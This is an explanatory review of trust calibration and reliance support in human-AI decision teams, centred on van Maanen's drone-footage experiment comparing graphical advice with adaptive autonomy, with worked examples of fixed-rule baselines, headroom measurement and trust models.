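# Trust calibration in human-AI teams: graphical advice compared with adaptive autonomy

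## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of support

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an adviser to the adviser's reliability. The idea comes from research on automation, where pilots, ships' crews and plant operators work with machines that are usually right but occasionally badly wrong. It applies equally to a lawyer using a chatbot. Each of these people uses a decision aid, an automated system that gives its own answer to the task, and must repeatedly decide whether to follow it.

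People trust automation both too much and too little. Lee and See give examples of each in *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had already named these failures in *Humans and automation* (1997), calling over-reliance on automation misuse and its neglect disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which is also a risk for anyone who builds a machine to overrule people.

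One remedy is reliance support, a second system that estimates how far a person's trust is off and acts on the estimate. With graphical advice, the system shows the person the estimate and leaves the choice to them. With adaptive autonomy, it makes the choice itself once the estimated error grows large. Peter-Paul van Maanen, of the Dutch research institute TNO, and three colleagues compared the two in an experiment with simulated drone footage (the drone trial). The fuller account is a chapter of van Maanen's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010). The conference version is *Effects of Reliance Support on Team Performance by Advising and Adaptive Autonomy* (van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues, 2011).

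### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Van Maanen extends this definition to a person's own judgement. The extension matters here because someone who doubts an aid usually relies on their own judgement instead. An adviser is therefore any source the person can follow: themselves, a teammate or the decision aid.

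Reliance is the act of following an adviser. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the automation. Trust shapes the operator's intention to rely on the automation, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator who trusts the automation and means to use it may have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what the operator does.

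Recent evidence supports distinguishing trust from reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out, with predictions from a simulated AI that was wrong on four of the 15 cases. The trust participants reported afterwards correlated only weakly with how often they had agreed with the AI. Yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers tend to measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the machine's predictions. This is a particular problem for reliance support, which has little information besides a person's choices. Those choices don't show whether an operator ignored the aid out of distrust or ran out of time.

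Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the aid can do, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See separate calibration from two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a person with poor resolution hardly reacts when an aid gets much worse. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time, for example by trusting the aid on clear footage and doubting it on murky footage.

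### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a decision aid is right on 80% of cases and the person working with it on 70%. Suppose also that each case has two possible answers and that the two make their errors independently. Out of 100 cases, on average, this happens:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the aid agree in 62 cases, where it makes no difference whose answer the person follows. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree. In the 38 cases of disagreement here, the aid is right in 24 and the person in 14.

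The team therefore gets the right answer only if an adviser solves the task and the person then picks that adviser. This choice of adviser is the reliance decision. Van Maanen notes that it is extra work, because a person without an aid never has to compare two answers.

On a single case, over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter version that takes the person's first answer into account. Over-reliance is then giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and its counterpart, "incorrect self-reliance", is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. In the example, the first error is possible in 14 cases and the second in 24, and each error means one fewer correct answer.

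What a person gets out of the team depends on how they handle those 38 cases:

| How the person chooses | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows their own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 75 |
| Follows the aid in 24 of the 38 disagreements, picked at random | about 76 |
| Always follows the aid | 80 |
| Always picks whoever is right | 94 |

Surprisingly, the person in the third row follows the aid exactly as often as they should and still does worse than someone who never considers whether to follow it. Guo and colleagues distinguish between reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. The person in the third row has only discrimination loss, so telling them to trust the aid more or less would not address the problem.

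Always following the same adviser is a fixed rule, and Guo and colleagues use the better fixed rule as their baseline. It is also the right baseline for reliance support, because a support system that raises this team from 70 to 78 achieves less than an instruction to always use the aid would.

The fixed rule also exposes a weakness in counting errors case by case. Someone who always follows the aid over-relies 14 times in 100 and never under-relies, which would suggest that they should trust it less. But if nothing about a case hints at who is right, 80 is the best anyone can do. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams did better than the human alone and worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on the AI too little. By the case-by-case count, however, most of the loss came from people accepting the AI's mistakes. Guo and colleagues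 also object that such a count treats all errors alike, although following the wrong adviser matters far more when the human and the AI differ widely in their chance of being right.

### The drone task

The drone trial is the running example because it makes the reliance decision a separate step. Two participants sat at separate computers and could not talk to each other. Both watched the same computer-generated video, which resembled drone footage. They classified 98 areas, two at a time, by whether ground troops should attack them, help them or leave them alone. The aircraft flew a fixed route, so nobody had to steer.

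Participants classify an area by adding up the values of the objects in it. A tank counts 2, a rebel 1, a civilian −1 and a car −2. A total of 3 or more means attack, −3 or less means help, and anything from −2 to 2 means leave the area alone. An area with two tanks, a rebel and a civilian adds up to 4, so the troops should attack. A participant who overlooks one tank gets 2 and leaves the area alone. The hard part is seeing and counting everything in time, so two people with the same footage can reach different answers.

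Each area went through three phases:

1. In the advice phase both participants and the decision aid each gave a classification.
2. In the reliance phase each participant saw all three answers, in red for attack, green for help and yellow for leave alone, and indicated which adviser to rely on: themselves, the other participant or the aid.
3. In the feedback phase both participants learned the correct answer, and a green tick or a red cross appeared on the map.

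With three advisers, a participant can misjudge trust in more ways than in the 80/70 example, such as by trusting the teammate too much and the aid too little at the same time.

Van Maanen's thesis lists three conditions under which support for reliance decisions makes sense, and the task meets them by design. First, it must not be obvious whether the human or the machine performs better, because otherwise the fixed rule would be enough. Second, both must be able to produce an answer, and their answers must be interchangeable. Third, there must be some feedback, so that both can learn who is reliable. The third condition is the hardest to meet in real work. According to the thesis, feedback outside the laboratory is often late, incomplete or inaccurate, and a drone operator in the field would seldom learn within moments whether an area had needed help.

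### Monitor, compare, intervene

Graphical advice and adaptive autonomy share the same machinery up to the last step. The system first records what happens: who gave which answer, whom the participant followed and who turned out to be right. From this record it makes two estimates for every adviser. Descriptive trust is how much the participant seems to trust that adviser, and the system needs the participant's behaviour to estimate it. Prescriptive trust is how much trust the adviser's record warrants, and for this the outcomes are enough. Both run from 0 to 1, and the system subtracts one from the other:

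trust gap = descriptive trust − prescriptive trust

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. The original papers call this gap "trust appropriateness", which is confusing because its best value is zero. The system intervenes when the gap is large enough, then redoes all its estimates after the next round of feedback.

A participant might keep their own answer through a series of disagreements in which the aid was mostly right. The system might then put descriptive trust in the aid at 0.45 and prescriptive trust at 0.75. The gap of −0.30 means the participant should rely on the aid more.

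This approach has two weaknesses. First, van Maanen and colleagues describe the loop in general as a comparison of actual with optimal reliance, but their formula compares two kinds of trust, so the system treats trust and the act of relying as nearly interchangeable. Second, prescriptive trust is based on an adviser's past performance and includes no information about the area now on the screen, where the usually weaker adviser may have had the better view. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, a track record can help with reliance loss, but it can help with discrimination loss only insofar as the better adviser changes over time and the record keeps up with those changes.

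Designers still build the loop in this form. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) put it into a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions. Their system estimates the user's trust from accepted and rejected outputs and the user's own ratings. It estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness from evidence that a human observer enters by hand. When the difference between the two estimates crosses a threshold, the system warns the user and gives the language model an extra prompt, so the intervention can change the advice as well as the user's view of it. After 144 logged steps over fifteen sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that a difference between two single numbers is a poor trigger and that the system should work from the underlying evidence, partly because the machine-side estimate started from a general benchmark that had little to do with the task. Their study was a trial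 run of a prototype and did not test whether the loop improves decisions, but their criticism also applies to the drone system.

### Advice and takeover

The two supports differ in who decides how much the person relies on the adviser. Graphical advice leaves that decision to the person. In the basic design, an upward arrow on the screen means "rely on this adviser more", a downward arrow means "rely on it less", and no arrow means that the system has detected nothing to correct. The person can weigh the arrow against what they have just seen in the footage, and may ignore it.

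Adaptive autonomy changes who makes the decision according to the size of the estimated error. When the error is small, the person decides. When it is moderate, the system prepares a decision and the person has a limited time to stop it. When it is large, the system decides, and the person's choice no longer counts for that area.

In the drone trial, adaptive autonomy chooses among the three answers already given, without analysing the video itself. It picks the answer from the adviser with the highest prescriptive trust, who may well be the participant. The system can therefore overrule a participant who wanted to follow the aid and use the participant's own first answer instead.

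## Checking whether people's reliance decisions need support

Both kinds of reliance support are based on the assumption that people miss correct answers by following the wrong adviser. Designers should measure how many are missed before building such a system. Van Maanen, van Dongen and Klos, in a chapter of van Maanen's thesis, start from the view that operators often rely too little on automated help. Their evidence comes largely from students doing a pattern-learning task. Their data also show that designers can easily overrate what support adds.

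### Under-reliance in a pattern-learning task

Van Maanen and colleagues asked 79 students to predict on each trial whether the next number would be 1, 2 or 3. The numbers followed a repeating pattern (2, 3, 1, 2, 3), but the experimenters changed 10% of them at random so that nobody could predict perfectly. A decision aid made its own predictions and was right 70% of the time on average. The students found out the correct number after every trial. They practised on 40 trials and then completed two blocks of 100.

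Forty of the students gave their own prediction, saw the aid's and then gave a final answer. The other 39 saw the aid's prediction first and answered once. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that reliance shows only when a person and an aid disagree. Without a first answer, nobody can tell whether they disagreed, so reliance can be observed only in the first group.

After each block, the students estimated how often they and the aid had been right. The answer-first group estimated 63% for the aid and 48.5% for themselves, so they rated the aid about 30% more reliable than themselves. Yet when the aid contradicted their first answer, they followed it only 52% of the time.

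Van Maanen and colleagues argue that students who went by these ratings alone would have followed the aid at least 30% more often than their own judgment. That benchmark is too lenient, because someone who thinks the aid is more reliable, and knows nothing else about the trial, does best by following it in every disagreement. But the students may well have known something else, such as that the pattern had just repeated as they expected. The 52% therefore shows that they did not act on their ratings alone, but not how many more answers they would have got right if they had.

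Three factors together explained 38% of the variance in reliance, each contributing about equally: how much students trusted the aid compared with themselves, how well they understood its reasoning compared with their own, and how responsible they felt for the result. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the understandability of their own reasoning at 0.64 and the aid's at −0.93. The aid's low rating is unsurprising because it gave no reasons. Van Maanen and colleagues did not vary how much the aid explained, so the result cannot show that explanations would have made students follow it more. Most of their tests also count each student's two blocks as separate observations, which makes the evidence from 40 people look stronger than it is.

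The students' ratings were surprisingly accurate. They underestimated the aid by 7 percentage points and themselves by 4, so they perceived a difference of 14.5 points when the real one was about 17.5. Their trust was close to calibrated, but their reliance did not match it. A support system that infers trust from choices would have inferred that they trusted the aid too little, and might have told them that the aid was better than they were, which they already believed.

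Practice improved the students' estimates of themselves but not of the aid. They underestimated themselves by 5 points in the first block, but the underestimate in the second block was not statistically significant. They underestimated the aid by 7 points in the first block and 8 in the second. They were also less willing to attribute the aid's mistakes to temporary or uncontrollable causes than they were to explain their own mistakes that way.

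Asking people to answer before they see the aid's advice could make them stick to their first answer. Among students who trusted themselves more than the aid, final answers matched the aid's in 68% of trials in the answer-first group and 72% in the advice-first group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all students, both groups matched the aid in about 72% of trials. The side effect looks small enough to accept, since reliance can't be observed without an initial answer.

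### A fixed rule would have done nearly as well

*Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007) examines how much the students' choices hurt their performance. It uses data from 43 students who had done the answer-first task twice, with 101 trials each time, to calculate how well a machine would have done if it had made the reliance decisions. The machine keeps a running estimate of how often the student and the aid are each right, and follows whichever has the higher estimate. This was a simulation after the fact, so no student saw or reacted to the machine's decisions.

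The choice of adviser matters only when exactly one of the two is right, which happened in 47.64% of trials. In those trials, the students picked the right adviser 58.65% of the time, while the machine's rule did so 66.38% of the time. The difference was significant, and van Maanen and colleagues concluded that the rule outperforms people at reliance decisions.

The paper also reports, with little discussion, that the aid was the one that was right in 65.81% of the same trials. Always following the aid would therefore have scored 65.81%, with no model of trust. The machine's rule scored 7.73 points higher than the students, and this fixed rule would have scored 7.16 points higher. Over all trials, the machine's rule beats the fixed rule by about one correct answer in 370.

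Scores over all trials lead to the same conclusion. Van Maanen and colleagues report the figures for the students' choices and the two machine rules. The others follow from the aid's 70% accuracy and the percentages above:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct in all trials |
|---|---|
| Student's first answer | about 55% |
| Student chooses after seeing the aid's answer | 66% |
| Second-level rule (explained below) | 69% |
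| Machine's reliance rule | 70% |
| Always follow the aid | 70% |
| Perfect chooser, who always picks a right adviser if there is one | about 86% |

The aid helped the students a good deal, but they would have done better still by copying it.

The task's designers wanted students and the aid to be about equally good, at 70%, so that choosing between them would be hard, but the students reached only about 55% alone. The aid's errors also fell at random around a steady average, so a running record could reveal little beyond the fact that the aid was better.

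The machine's rule has the advantage of working without prior knowledge of which adviser is better, and it can favor the occasional student who outperforms the aid. But a short trial period would also show which adviser is better for each student. If the students' results roughly followed a bell curve, picking the better adviser for each student with hindsight would have scored about 67% on the trials that matter, slightly more than the machine's rule.

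Van Maanen and colleagues also tried a second-level rule, which they call meta-reliance. When the student and the machine disagree about whom to follow, the rule follows whichever of them has made better reliance decisions in the past. Exactly one of the two reliance decisions was right in 22.04% of trials, and the rule picked it in 59.80% of those. Always accepting the machine's reliance decision would have scored 59.15%. The difference was far from significant and amounts to about one extra correct answer per 700 trials.

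In the remaining 40.85% of these cases, the student had chosen correctly and the machine had not. That is 9 of every 100 trials, much more than the difference between the two machine rules. Some of these correct choices were luck, but probably not all. If the students had followed the aid in a random 52% of the trials that mattered, they would have scored about 51%. They scored 58.65%, so they seem to have had some idea of when to doubt the aid. A system that used this knowledge could beat the fixed rule, but a running score of past successes does not contain it.

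### How to measure the headroom

The same comparison works for any team of a person and an aid, provided someone can establish the right answers for a sample of cases:

1. Let the person and the aid answer the same cases independently, and score each of them alone.
2. Find the best fixed rule by taking the adviser who scored higher. Choose it on one set of cases and score it on another, because hindsight flatters it.
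3. Show the person the aid's answers and score the final answers they give.
4. Score a perfect chooser by counting the cases in which at least one adviser was right.

If people score below the fixed rule, simply telling them to use the better adviser could recover the difference, which was 4 points for the students. Support that judges case by case could improve on the fixed rule by at most the gap between that rule and the perfect chooser, which was 16 points for the students.

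No real system will capture all of the headroom, because a perfect chooser has to know the answer already. Guo and colleagues use a fairer ceiling, the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task with the same information. A builder could train a model to predict who is right from what is known at the time, such as the type of case or each adviser's confidence. If this model cannot outperform the fixed rule on new cases, support that uses the same information is unlikely to either. Working with payoffs also lets the builder count a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm.

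The headroom depends on how often the person and the aid are wrong on the same cases, as well as on how accurate each is. In the earlier example of an 80% aid and a 70% person, a perfect chooser reached 94% because their errors were independent. It would reach only 80% if the person were never right when the aid was wrong, and 100% if the two were never wrong together. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty (2026)* works out how errors must be related for a team to beat both of its members. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions across a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people helped little.

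The headroom also provides a test of van Maanen's condition that neither adviser is plainly better. To meet it, the perfect chooser must score well above the best fixed rule. Similar accuracy isn't necessary for this, because a weak adviser who is right where the strong one is wrong leaves plenty of headroom. Nor is it sufficient, because two equally accurate advisers who make the same mistakes leave none. Measuring headroom also requires his other two conditions, interchangeable answers and feedback, although old cases with known outcomes can provide the feedback.

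### Misreliance with current AI

Like the students, people working with an aid commonly do better than a person alone but worse than the aid alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which combinations of people and AI beat unaided people on average but did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, involving the person often lowered performance.

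*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) allows the fixed-rule comparison on a larger scale. It reanalysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted a person's wrong answer 21 times and a person's right answer 13 times. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was correct, and kept their own in 80% of those where they were correct. They were therefore right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have made them right in 21.

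Berger and colleagues propose a different remedy. When the first person and the AI disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets. Based on their average figures, however, the second person gets about 21 of the 34 disagreements right, the same number as always following the AI would. But in datasets where advised people already beat the AI, the tie-breaker increased their lead. The method needs the second person in 22% to 49% of cases across datasets.

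A fixed rule in favour of the machine is not always allowed. Berger and colleagues note that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. The comparison is still useful in those cases because it shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving the decision to a human, and how much a support system would have to recover.

Berger's participants mostly ignored the AI, but people can also follow it too readily. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The corresponding rates for Berger's participants were 34% and 20%. The comparison is rough because the studies count adoption differently, but people in the 2026 experiment followed the AI more than twice as often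 as Berger's participants and were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

Some teams do beat the fixed rule. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)*, people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded. The AI did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers who used it did better than the AI alone on most of them. They caught most of its mistakes and generally accepted its correct recommendations.

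The clearest case of a team with little need for help comes from competitive trivia. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game a team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and finally settled on an answer that counted. Over 1,440 such decisions the results were:

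| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Perfect choice between the two AI agents | 77.6% |
| Perfect choice among the team and both agents | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Gor and colleagues do not report how the better agent of each pair scored on its own, but always following that agent cannot score above 77.6%. The teams scored higher than that, and slightly higher than a perfect chooser, because they could also give a new answer after reading the agents' explanations. A system that only chooses among the three existing answers, as adaptive autonomy does in the drone trial, would not have improved the teams' overall score and could have blocked some of those new answers.

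The teams still made some bad reliance decisions. Gor and colleagues calculate that teams whose first answer was wrong failed to use correct AI help 3.9% of the time, and that teams whose first answer was right switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. These rates are approximate at best. The second is based on 666 decisions that should all have started with a correct human answer, but 42.8% of 1,440 gives only about 616 such decisions.

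About half of the missed help came from one unusual situation, in which one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. This happened in 31 decisions, and the teams stayed wrong in 20 of them (64.5%). Support could focus on this situation, though 20 cases are few to design for. The agents' confidence scores would not help much, because when advisers disagreed, choosing by confidence was little better than guessing.

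People follow an AI more when its assessments agree, even if agreement doesn't make it more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photos and technical specifications. Some could see whether the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. Seeing agreement led them to follow the AI more, although the researchers had chosen cases so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing disagreement did not change what they did. It's worth checking on past cases whether agreement predicts correct answers before displaying it as a reason for trust.

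Applying the trivia result to ordinary workplaces would require measuring again. The question writers deliberately wrote questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, which creates headroom. The players were experts at the task and saw how their agents performed from round to round. Newer models would also change every AI score in the table, so each measurement applies only to the aid tested.

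Gor and colleagues found more room for improvement where teams had to decide before seeing an answer. In another part of the game, the AI agents could answer on their own, a wrong answer could lose the team points, and a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. These figures depend on estimates, since nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if the agent had not answered.

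## Estimating how much a person trusts and how much they should

A support system estimates how much a person trusts each adviser and how much they should, which is called prescriptive trust. Prescriptive trust is easier to estimate because it only requires counting the adviser's right and wrong answers. The system can't observe the person's actual trust directly, so it has to infer it from their behaviour or ask them.

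### Prescriptive trust from a running score

Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen treat each answer from an adviser as the toss of a biased coin. The adviser is right with an unknown probability θ, and the system estimates θ from the adviser's record. It represents what is known about θ as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, r and s:

density of θ ∝ θ^(r−1) × (1 − θ)^(s−1)

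The mean of this curve is r/(r+s), and the system uses the mean as its estimate of prescriptive trust.

Suppose the adviser now answers N cases and gets n of them right. For any given θ, the probability of that result is proportional to θ^n × (1 − θ)^(N−n). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the earlier curve, so the exponents add up:

new density of θ ∝ θ^(r+n−1) × (1 − θ)^(s+N−n−1)

The result is another Beta distribution, with r+n in place of r and s+N−n in place of s, so the system adds 1 to r after every right answer and 1 to s after every wrong one.

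The estimate also needs starting values for r and s. With r = 1 and s = 1, every θ is equally likely and the estimate starts at 0.5. Someone guessing among three answers is right only a third of the time, so van Maanen and colleagues start at r = 1 and s = 2, which gives 0.33.

After ten cases in which the person was right seven times and the aid eight times, the estimates are:

| | Right | Wrong | r | s | Estimate r/(r+s) | 95% range for θ |
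|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Aid | 8 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 0.43 to 0.90 |

The rule therefore selects the aid's answer at the next disagreement. But the two ranges overlap almost entirely, and if the two records are treated as independent, the probability that the aid is the better adviser is only about 67%. The aid also leads by only one case. If the person is right on the eleventh case and the aid is wrong, both stand at 9/14 and the rule produces a tie.

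A short record often fails to show which adviser is better, even when one clearly is. In the earlier example, the aid is right on 80% of cases and the person on 70%, with independent errors. After ten cases, the aid has more correct answers than the person 60% of the time, the same number 18% of the time and fewer 22% of the time. After about 100 cases, the aid is ahead 94% of the time. A session of the drone trial had 98 cases.

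A plain count also gives a success from an hour ago the same weight as one from a moment ago, which is wrong if the adviser has got better or worse. Van Maanen and colleagues therefore multiply the old counts by a discount factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. This makes the estimate react faster but limits the evidence behind it. With λ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on never add up to more than ten cases' worth of evidence, however long the system runs. Even for an adviser who is never wrong, the estimate can't rise above 11/13, or about 0.85. A builder has to balance the risk of missing a real change in an adviser against the risk of reacting to chance, and the right balance depends on how often advisers change in the work itself.

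*Who Should I Trust* (2023) replaces the single running score with an estimate of the person's chance of being right on the current case. The method fits a decision tree to the person's past decisions, lets the person correct the resulting rules, and weights known cases by their distance from the current one. However, it requires cases described by a fixed set of features and a person willing to check the rules.

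### Two models of a person's trust

A descriptive model has to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. Hoogendoorn, Jaffry and van Maanen compared two such models in another chapter of van Maanen's thesis, using the drone task. After each area, every adviser received a penalty of 0 for a good answer, 0.5 for a neutral one or 1 for a poor one. Both models use these penalties to calculate the participant's trust in each adviser, and predict that the participant will rely on the most trusted one.

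The independent trust model treats each adviser separately. New trust is a weighted average of old trust and the latest result:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (1 − penalty)

The parameter λ measures how slowly a person's trust changes. With λ = 0.9 and a previous trust of 0.6, a good answer raises trust to 0.64 and a poor one lowers it to 0.54.

The relative trust model treats advisers as competitors. It keeps one score for positive trust and one for negative trust, and the person's trust in an adviser is the difference between them. After a good answer, an adviser's positive trust P changes at the rate:

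β × [η × (1 − P) + (1 − η) × (P/average − 1) × P × (1 − P)]

Here "average" is the mean positive trust across all advisers, β is how strongly the person reacts to new experience, and η is how much they judge each adviser separately. Negative trust follows the same formula after a poor answer. After a neutral answer, both scores fade at a rate set by γ.

Suppose a participant's positive trust is 0.6 in themselves, 0.3 in the teammate and 0.3 in the aid, so the average is 0.4. At η = 1 the comparison has no effect, and a good answer raises positive trust in whoever gave it. At η = 0 only the comparison counts. A good answer from the participant then raises their trust in themselves at a rate of 0.12β, while a good answer from the aid lowers their trust in the aid at a rate of 0.05β. This would be an absurd rule for how much trust the aid deserves, but it may describe how trust changes in someone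 who already has a favourite.

Hoogendoorn and colleagues fitted the parameters to each participant by trying every value in steps of 0.01 and keeping those that best reproduced the participant's choices. This took 31 milliseconds for the independent model and 3 minutes 20 seconds for the relative model. They fitted each model on one of a participant's two sessions, tested it on the other, and then swapped the sessions. The relative model predicted 80% of choices and the independent model 72%, a significant difference. The drone trial used the relative model for descriptive trust and tuned it to each participant with an extra ten-minute session without support.

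The 80% accuracy, with three advisers to choose from, is hard to interpret because Hoogendoorn and colleagues do not say how well a trivial prediction would have done, such as that participants stay with the adviser they chose last time. If someone relies on their own answer in 80% of areas, a model that always predicts that choice is also right 80% of the time. The sample was also small, with 17 usable participants counted once in each direction, and the researchers removed three of the 34 pairs of results as outliers.

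A programming error may also have handicapped the independent model. In the part of the code printed in the chapter's appendix, this model averages the penalties without subtracting them from 1. In the relative model's code, as in the text, a low penalty counts as good. As printed, the independent model would give the most trust to the adviser who made the most serious errors. The chapter omits the code that calls these routines, and that code may correct the error. If it does not, the comparison provides little evidence about whether relative trust describes people better.

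Hoogendoorn and colleagues also checked the models' assumptions against the participants' choices. When one adviser did strictly better than the others for at least five steps in a row, every participant for whom this happened chose that adviser at least once during that stretch or soon after. This is a weak test, since a single choice was enough to pass it. To test relativity, they checked whether people chose an adviser with the same record at a different rate when the other advisers' records changed. This held for 68% of participants at the longest interval tested, but ordinary fluctuation in choices would also produce different rates.

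A more basic limitation of the relative model as a monitor is that its equations use only the advisers' results. The participant's choices affect the parameters only during fitting, so if someone suddenly stopped following the aid, their descriptive trust would not reflect this until the next fitting. According to the paper on the drone trial, its arrows also responded to recent reliance behaviour, but the paper does not explain how. If the system used the equations as published, it compared two formulas applied to the same record of right and wrong answers, one of them fitted to the participant.

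### How errors enter the trust gap

The trust gap for an adviser is descriptive trust minus prescriptive trust, so it contains the errors of both models:

estimated gap = true gap + error in descriptive trust − error in prescriptive trust

In the earlier example, descriptive trust in the aid was estimated at 0.45 and prescriptive trust at 0.75, a gap of −0.30. Suppose the person's actual trust was 0.60 and the appropriate level was 0.70. The true gap was then −0.10, and errors of 0.15 and 0.05 in the two estimates tripled it. When the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. After ten cases, the Beta estimate of an adviser's reliability has a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the estimate of descriptive trust has a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about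 0.16.

The drone trial showed an arrow for any gap larger than 0.08. If an adviser is correct on 70% of cases and a person's trust in it is 0.70, that trust is exactly right. A system that knows this trust perfectly and estimates prescriptive trust with the undiscounted Beta model would still calculate a gap large enough to show an arrow about 65% of the time after ten cases, and 18% of the time after 50.

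Nearly all of these early false alarms wrongly flag over-trust, because the starting value of 0.33 keeps the estimate low. An adviser who gets exactly 7 out of 10 right is rated at 0.62, which is low enough to make a well-calibrated person look too trusting. A builder can avoid many of these errors by starting from the accuracy measured in a trial period, or by waiting for a longer record before intervening.

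The two numbers may not be on the same scale either. Prescriptive trust in the Beta model is a probability of being right, while descriptive trust in the relative model is a difference between two scores, which the program converts to a number from 0 to 1. An adviser who has earned neither trust nor distrust gets 0.5 in the relative model and 0.33 in the Beta model, so the two numbers differ by 0.17 from the start.

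Fitting the model to choices does not solve this problem. The model predicts that a person will choose the first of three advisers whether trust in them is 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10 or 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Its 80% accuracy therefore shows that it often ranked the adviser the participant chose first, but the trust gap depends on the trust values themselves, whose accuracy Hoogendoorn and colleagues did not test.

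### Later ways of inferring trust

A hidden Markov model can update its estimate of a person's trust from their choices. It assumes that the person has an unobserved state that changes from case to case and affects what they do. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used three such states, labelled low, medium and high trust. The first state depends on the person's background and the first task. Each later state depends on the previous state, the current task and whether the last choice turned out well. The model gives the probability that a person in a given state will accept the AI's recommendation.

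Li and colleagues tested the model on 245 online workers, who judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker did 20 tasks, and the AI was right on 15 of them. The model predicted individual choices better than standard machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh costs and benefits, and a fixed formula for how trust changes. The fixed formula sometimes predicted the share of the group that accepted the advice just as well, but it was significantly worse at predicting individual choices. Reliance support acts on individuals, so fitting the group's average curve well is not enough to justify using a model.

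It is less clear that the hidden states are trust. Li and colleagues used no trust ratings. They ordered the three states by how often people in them accepted the AI's recommendations, then named them. Some of the transitions look odd under those names. After accepting a recommendation, people in the low state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to medium if the advice had been correct than if it had been wrong. Workers also did not commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so "acceptance" includes cases in which they independently agreed with it. The model may predict choices well, but its three states are categories, so they can't be subtracted from a probability.

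In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem of scale by modelling what people remember, using ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. The model stores each experience with an aid as a record of the situation, the choice and the outcome. It estimates the aid's reliability by blending the stored outcomes, giving more weight to memories that are recent, frequent or similar to the current situation. Each experience's contribution to a memory's strength falls with the square root of its age, so after 100 time units it is still a tenth of what it was after one. By contrast, under the discount factor of 0.9, a result from 100 cases ago has practically no weight.

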